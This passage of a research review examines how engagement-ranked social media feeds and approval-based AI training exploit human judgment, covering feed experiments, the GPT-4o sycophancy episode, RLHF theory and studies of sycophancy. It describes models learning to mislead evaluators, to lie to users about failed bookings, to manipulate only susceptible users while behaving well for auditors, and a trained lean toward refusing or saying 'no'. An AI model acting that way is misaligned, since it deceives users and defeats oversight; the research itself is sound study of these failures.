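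In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), Brady, Crockett and two colleagues tracked outrage over time in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people, using a program trained to recognize it. When someone's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, that person expressed about 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. This daily change is small, but users get new feedback every day. In two experiments with 240 people on a simulated site, likes for outraged posts also led participants to choose such posts more often.

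None of this shows that the outrage was mistaken, because some things deserve it. A 2023 study by Brady and colleagues came closer to showing an error. The researchers asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt soon after they posted, then asked other people to judge the same posts. The readers perceived more outrage than the users had reported. In further experiments, feeds with more of these misread posts made people think a group was more hostile and extreme.

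People judge their opponents' character by that factual error, though learning what the posters actually felt would correct it. A system that promotes angry-looking posts could therefore exploit the error without anyone intending it. Consistent with this, the review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes evidence that digital media may increase perceived polarization more than actual polarization.

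### What people react to and what they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they would choose for themselves. The researchers surveyed 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets isolates what the algorithm adds to people's own choices about whom to follow.

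The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan than the recent ones and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. The political tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selections. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

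Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selections, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a passable measure of what people wanted in general but a poor one for political tweets, where the anger was strongest.

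When the researchers reordered each user's tweets to put the ones that user said they wanted at the top, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so it would be too simple to conclude that people are hostile on impulse and fair on reflection. If enjoying such attacks is a moral error, it also appears in people's stated preferences. However, answering a survey question about 20 times in a row is hardly deep reflection, and the users had only about 20 tweets to choose from.

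In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar gap using people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model identified which of these each post expressed. The values in posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' own fairly well (average rank correlation 0.30). The values the algorithm amplified correlated at −0.15 with users' own, so it tended to promote what people cared about less. For example, it demoted posts about caring and promoted posts about following rules.

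Replies may explain part of this. People's likes and reposts usually reflected their values, but their replies did so much less, and Democrats' replies slightly conflicted with their values. X may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm may show them more such posts, leading to more replies. This would repeat the mistake Facebook made with the angry emoji. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop experimentally, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. In a replication, the amplified values still conflicted with Democrats' values but matched Republicans' very slightly.

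### A well-meaning platform that misreads its users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a simple model to show that a platform could make such mistakes even if it cared only about its users' welfare. In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants.

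While the reflective side is interested, it gets an average value v from each post. After each post it stays interested with probability q. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive side ignores all of this and moves on to the next post with probability p, even when the reflective side has had enough. On average, a session therefore contains 1/(1 − q) posts that the user wanted to see, then p/(1 − p) more that they see only because they can't stop. The average session length is

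1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the average net benefit to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. As an example with invented numbers, suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, and a platform compares its original feed with two new ones.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per session | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
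| More interesting | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More compulsive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |

Both new feeds raise the average session from 10 posts to 14, so a platform that measures only session length would rate them equally. If it chose the compulsive feed and kept making it more compulsive, sessions would lengthen to 15 posts, and the user would then get no benefit. Going any further would make the user quit abruptly, even though engagement had risen at every step until then.

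Compulsive posts may also be more valuable. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the user's benefit rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5, and sessions average 11 posts. Increasing engagement a little would therefore help users. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.9, when sessions average nearly 19 posts and the benefit is zero.

The loss in this model comes entirely from captured attention, and a user who can't stop scrolling has not approved of anything, morally or otherwise. The model would also apply to moral anger if people react to hostile posts on impulse and would rather not have seen them, which is roughly what Milli and colleagues found with political tweets. The model also assumes that the user's reflective side is right. If that side has a blind spot, the platform would be optimizing for the wrong target.

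### Experiments that changed the feed

If ranking by engagement distorts people's judgment of their opponents, changing the ranking should change that judgment. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. But over three months, their political knowledge, opinions on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

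A companion experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's own researchers had blamed for spreading toxic content. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that removing them did not change political attitudes either.

These results are good evidence against ranking making individual users much more hostile from month to month. They are weaker evidence about its total effect, partly because the newest-first feed contained more political content and more untrustworthy content than the algorithm's feed. Everyone in the experiment was also still reading posts by publishers and politicians who had spent years learning what the algorithm rewarded.

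Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which appeared in *Science* the following year. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and flagged any post with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

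On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term change in how Americans feel about the other party. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference had faded by the final survey.

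This is the best experimental evidence that a feed can exploit a weakness in how people judge others. The extension assigned feeds at random, and the parties behaved the same way whichever feed a person had, so the difference in feeling came from which posts people saw, not from anything their opponents had done. But the effects are small and imprecise (the warming could plausibly have been from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees), and feeling warmer toward people is not quite the same as judging them morally.

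It is also unclear whether a system optimizing for engagement would have chosen these posts. Political posts got more engagement than others, but flagged posts got no more than other political posts. Moving flagged posts down the feed had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and shared things. Facebook got a similar result when it stopped counting angry reactions, so at least some of the hostility in these feeds added little engagement.

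Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a reason why switching off an algorithm might do so little. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one shifted users' opinions in a conservative direction. These users became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after the researchers switched it off.

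Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party or how satisfied they were with life. But the algorithm did raise engagement and change some moral judgments, such as whether prosecutors were treating Trump fairly. Whether it exploited a blind spot depends on which judgments were wrong. A conservative could argue that the algorithm corrected the bias of users' previous sources. One test would be to tell users how the algorithm had selected their posts and see whether they kept their new opinions.

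### Findings in court

The most detailed judicial findings so far on engagement-driven design concern teenagers and appear in New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a decision against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. A jury had already ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about risks to young people. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay a further $567 million and to limit how much teenagers use Facebook and Instagram, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026).

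The judge found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement in ways that harm teenagers. In a 2020 internal presentation, staff were told that emotion, novelty and reward drive teenagers' decisions and leave them vulnerable while their brains are still developing. By 2022 the company estimated that 18 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use and 7 per cent used the app late at night. In 2023 its researchers noted that engagement counted especially heavily in ranking for teenagers.

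The evidence that this caused mental illness is less direct. New Mexico students who used social media more than once an hour were 25 per cent more likely than others to have attempted suicide, but unhappy teenagers may also use it more. An expert witness who adjusted for other factors in the survey estimated that, of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern, 21 per cent would not have had one without social media. That estimate is only sound if the adjustment covered every relevant factor. The judge also accepted that Meta's services have real value for many people and that other companies share responsibility for the harm.

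These findings are about captured attention, since a teenager scrolling at two in the morning is not making a moral judgment. The judge's findings on adults who prey on children show a different problem. In an internal test in 2019, 26 per cent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In 2020 an employee wrote that the feature suggesting people a user may know was responsible for 80 per cent of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. The system had correctly predicted what these adults would engage with. Nobody judged the result to be morally acceptable, but the score left out the children's safety, just as the score in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out diversity and community wellbeing.

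## Does training on human approval teach AI models to exploit their judges?

A language model writes its own answers, so training on approval can change what it says, whereas a social media feed can only rank posts that people have already written. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

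OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, which reflect qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

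OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users over the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

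The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just pushed the model towards better thumbs ratings, and if people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in a test of whether people like it. The expert testers were the only check that used a different kind of judgment. OpenAI has not published an experiment that adds or removes the thumbs score alone, so how much that score contributed to the problem is the company's own estimate.

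OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help with flattery that users grow tired of, but not with flattery that permanently changes what they think of themselves, because those users would stay satisfied.

### How training can amplify agreement

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model writes one answer that agrees and another that corrects the user. If raters choose the agreeable answer a little more often, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and training makes agreement more common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens and how large the effect is.

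They start from the usual RLHF objective, the reward minus a KL penalty. The model that does best on this objective reweights the original model's answers, multiplying the probability of each one by e^(βr) and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the optimization pressure. It follows that

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(βr). The formula can also be written as

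change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is how often the original model agrees, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among its agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among the others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original model agrees with a certain false belief 20 per cent of the time, and that every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correction scores 0. Training raises agreement to 40 per cent with β = 1 and to 83 per cent with β = 3.

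Training can increase agreement even when agreeing answers score worse on average than corrections, because e^(βr) gives extra weight to very high scores. Suppose instead that nine in ten agreeing answers score −1 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 4. Agreeing answers then average −0.5, which is worse than the corrections. Weak pressure (β = 0.1) reduces agreement slightly, from 20 to 19.4 per cent, but at β = 1 the charming answers get enough weight to raise it to 59 per cent. A developer who tested only weak pressure would conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

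The change in agreement also depends on p(1 − p), which is close to 0 if the original model almost always corrects a particular falsehood. In that case, a moderately biased reward will change little. Training amplifies agreement that the model already shows some of the time, so its effect depends on how much sycophancy earlier training has left in the model. The same is true of best-of-N, which changes agreement by N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the original model's answers that score no higher than the one in question.

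Shapira and colleagues then asked which ratings produce a biased reward. They took every pair of answers in which one agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it, and averaged the log-odds that raters prefer the one that agrees. If the reward model can fit the ratings exactly, it scores agreeing answers higher on average than corrections when the result is positive, and lower when it is negative.

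Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction. Suppose they compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. Sixty per cent of raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of the first nine, but only 1 per cent prefer it to the tenth, which is very well written. The average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer is then about −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

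Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do with the thumbs buttons.

To see how common biased rewards are, they took factual questions from standard datasets and added a mistaken hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user questioned the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

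This tilt predicted how optimization would change sycophancy. When the researchers used best-of-N, sycophancy rose with N on the tilted prompts and fell on the rest. They had measured the tilt on a different model's answers, so this was a real test of the prediction. The same reward model therefore made answers more truthful on most prompts and less truthful on a large minority, which a developer who looked only at the average could miss. The questions were factual, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often reward models favour agreement with a user's moral mistakes.

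Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction. When the user's belief is false, training subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees, where

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative. In the first example, with β = 1, the penalty is 1, which cancels the agreeing answers' lead and returns agreement to 20 per cent. They proved that, of all the models that agree no more often than the original did, this correction yields the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

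They did not train a model with this penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty leaves whatever sycophancy the original model had. It also requires a program that detects agreement, which a strongly optimized model might learn to evade by endorsing the user through tone or selective facts. And it applies only to false beliefs, so developers need to know the correct answer. They can look that up for a trivia question, but not for whether a user was right to stop speaking to a brother.

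### Tracing sycophancy through training

To build a chat model, developers first pretrain a base model to predict text. They then train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and on comparisons between answers (preference training). Researchers have usually blamed preference training for sycophancy, but few have measured how sycophantic models were before that stage.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user argues with it. Another measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinion, so 50 per cent would be neutral. The third, the ELEPHANT benchmark, measures excessive protection of a user's self-image. All scores are percentages, and higher scores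 mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
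| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came from a stage that follows preference training and rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. In that stage, OLMo 3's score on opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent.

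The 92 per cent figure can understate the effect of preference training because it compares whole scores rather than increases. Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the preference-trained one, and preference training contributed 7.2 of those points, more than a third. On the self-image test, however, nearly all the increase came before preference training in all three models.

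Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. Examples from the two training stages triggered it about as strongly, but supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the other stage. The four datasets that triggered it most in each model all came from supervised fine-tuning.

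These findings don't rule out human approval as a cause of the sycophancy. Larger AI models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and developers had already trained those models on preferences. The small models could have inherited sycophancy that people's ratings produced in the larger ones, but nobody can check without the larger models' training records. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues scored a collection of human preferences from Stanford, and it triggered the pattern less than either stage's data did.

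### Why the studies disagree

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite with OLMo 3. They asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with short objections such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 per cent of the time after preference training.

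But much of that increase had little to do with human approval. OLMo 3's developers had made about half of the comparisons by asking a large model and a tiny one the same question and always labelling the large model's answer as better. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. Almost none of the training examples showed a user disputing an answer, and the preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones. Even so, the trained model picked up the large model's tendency to give in. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these comparisons alone, it gave in 35 per cent of the time, and when they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answer was always preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

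Filtering out suspicious examples did not remove the effect, even after 60,000 of them were discarded. So a model can become sycophantic from training on comparisons that contain no visible sycophancy and no person has judged. An increase in sycophancy during preference training is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to exploit its raters.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers have been using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. A model can be swayed by a claim that appears alongside the question, or it can abandon an answer it has already given when the user objects. They measured both in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished ones.

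They separated how firmly a model holds an answer from how much a user's claim moves it. Firmness is the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one, measured as a difference in log-probability, and the push is how much the claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so a push of 3 will overturn a lead of 2 but not a lead of 6. A finished model may therefore change its answers less often than a base model without giving the user's claims any less weight.

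Base models were already open to the first kind of influence, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training made the models' leads two to twenty times larger but mostly kept the same order of sources. When the user objected only with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. But the finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly. If the user named a different answer, several models switched almost every time, however firmly they had held their own, which looks more like obedience than weighing evidence.

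Yao and colleagues found that models already gave in after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made Tülu 3 give in less often and OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, give in more often.

The three studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Yang and colleagues also found that preference training made OLMo 3 give up more correct answers and Tülu 3 fewer, and Blank and colleagues found effects in the same directions. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on comparisons between the large and tiny models, it gave in more than twice as often. The effect of preference training on this behaviour therefore depends on which preferences developers use, as expected from the covariance theorem, since the covariance can be positive or negative.

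The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Before preference training, OLMo 3 gave up 60.5 per cent of its correct answers in Yang's test but only 12 per cent in Blank's. Yang's simulated users made increasingly elaborate arguments with citations, whereas Blank's made a single short objection. Base models are especially hard to compare because they have not learned to hold a conversation. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that four of five base models changed their answers only 0.2 to 4 per cent as often as the finished versions. In Yang's test, however, base models gave up correct answers more often than the finished versions did.

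Nobody has shown how much of the sycophancy in fine-tuning data originated in human ratings of earlier models. All three studies also relied mainly on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so preference training may affect sycophancy differently in the much larger models that most people use.

### What people's ratings reward

Looking at the ratings themselves is a more direct way to find out whether human approval favours sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between AI answers. An AI grader decided whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. In tests, the grader's labels matched people's about 92 per cent of the time.

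People only slightly preferred the more validating answer. In most comparisons, the two answers were about equally validating. In the rest, people chose the more validating answer more often, by a margin of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the claims deserved agreement.

Moral claims were an exception in the data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship with someone else, voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, compared with 14.2 points for valid factual claims. For the same kind of invalid claim, crowdworkers who rated answers for Anthropic favoured the more validating answer by 3.4 points. Participants in a project that recruited people from five countries to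 study differences in values favoured the less validating answer by 2.3 points.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a moral blind spot in the ratings used for training. It fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are most biased when they judge answers to their own questions, but the collections also differ in participants, instructions and topics. An AI grader decided which moral claims were invalid, which is itself a moral judgment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so they did not show that a model would learn the bias.

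Replacing the human raters with an AI judge can cause the same problem. In another experiment, an AI model wrote grading instructions for admirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. Without being asked to, it wrote instructions for "social harmony" that rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such qualities, the researchers trained small models on the instructions and, for comparison, on opposite instructions. Models trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average, against 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposite instructions. The researchers had picked these qualities because they expected them to cause problems, and 20 qualities chosen at random had no consistent effect.

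### Learning to convince evaluators

Sycophancy exploits people's preference for answers they agree with. A model trained on human approval might also learn to make its wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with people as the final judges.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In another, a model wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators did not know whether the model they were judging had been through RLHF, and they earned more for correct decisions.

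RLHF raised the human approval rate for answers by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose sharply.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
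| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and it stopped undermining its case by arguing for both answers. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. Evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

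As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models the same way but rewarded only correct answers. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the original rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often found these models' explanations unconvincing and chose "not sure". This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, taught the models to be persuasive when wrong.

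In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in how the experiment had produced those rewards. During training, the code cut the reading passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of questions could not be answered from the text the language model received. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could not tell which answers were true and could only reward arguments that sounded good.

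They repeated part of the reading experiment with a newer model, and gave both it and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, instead of staying flat. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation. Real raters do often lack the time or means to check an answer, but a reward model that receives none of the passage is an extreme case, and the original paper did not mention it. The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

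The original result still shows that a model can learn to fool people who are trying hard to catch it. The reward model lacked information it needed, as did the workers who watched the robot hand from a single camera angle. The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because when the reward model had the evidence, giving correct answers was apparently the easiest way to get a higher score.

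### Learning which users to exploit

Chandna and colleagues accept that models can learn to mislead people, and point out that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They distinguish users, who judge answers that flatter or disappoint them personally, from paid annotators, who follow instructions and judge other people's conversations.

In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll (one of the critics) and colleagues trained small open models on ratings from users simulated by another AI model. The settings included emotional support, travel bookings and political questions. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so earned better ratings. For example, a booking assistant might claim that a failed booking had succeeded, and a model offering emotional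 support might encourage a harmful habit if the user seemed to want permission.

The researchers then made most of the simulated users resistant to such behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the models learned to recognize these users from what they said about themselves. The models manipulated them and behaved appropriately with the rest.

In the worked example of the blind-spot judge, a search found a rare proposal that fooled one judge. Here the users were the judges, and training found the rare ones whom manipulation would please. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible user. If the auditor posed as an ordinary user, the model would probably behave well every time. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also mostly failed to reveal the problem.

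Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models learned subtler manipulation.

The experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people. The researchers designed the simulated susceptible users to reward bad behaviour and to reveal their susceptibility in conversation. Real users are less predictable, and companies combine user ratings with other scores.

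Later, the GPT-4o episode showed that feedback from real users can push a widely used commercial model towards sycophancy, though OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 leading finished models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and found that they respond to information about who is asking. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

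When given no user profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent from users who seemed open to it. These users were synthetic too, and the study did not establish that training on approval caused the pattern. But the pattern does mean that current models already adjust their agreement to the user, which is the ability that targeted manipulation would require. OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT's memory of a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

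### Moral biases stronger than people's own

Chat training can also change a model's moral judgments when the user has expressed no opinion for it to agree with. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave people and AI models the same moral dilemmas. The first of their four studies compared several leading models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas.

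In dilemmas where a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. They tended to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would have prevented more harm. Some philosophers would defend a preference for inaction, so this alone does not prove the models were wrong.

The second finding is that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might say no when someone asks whether to report a friend's fraud, and no again when the person asks whether to keep quiet about it. This is harder to defend than the first finding, because at least one of those answers must be wrong, whatever the right thing to do is. The researchers found the same biases with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

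Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably arise from it. They could not say which part was responsible. Raters may prefer cautious answers, or teaching the models to refuse dangerous requests may have made them too ready to say no in general. Some changes were for the better, as the models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good.

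A bias towards "no" is unlikely to please someone who hoped for a yes, so it doesn't look like an attempt to win approval. The bias still matters because developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, and a model trained to satisfy an AI judge could exploit moral errors that people do not make.

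## Does flattering advice distort users' moral judgment?

Flattering advice distorts a user's moral judgment only if the user believes it. The sycophancy tests described so far measured what models write, not whether users judge their own conduct differently after reading it. Two large studies from 2026 tested this on people, and their results seem to conflict.

### One quarrel told from two sides

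Many people ask chatbots about quarrels with friends, partners and relatives. Nobody can look up who was right, so it is hard to tell flattery from a sincere moral opinion that happens to favour the user. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by presenting each dispute from both sides. They took 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers say whether the writer was at fault. Readers had cleared the writer in all of these posts. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other party's point of view.

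In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say that. GPT-4o cleared both women, while Gemini cleared the daughter and faulted the mother.

A model with consistent moral views, whatever they are, should give the two narrators opposite verdicts. When Cheng and colleagues made 11 models answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", the models cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of pairs on average. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lowest of the 11, 22 per cent for GPT-5, and 68 per cent for a small Llama model, the highest.

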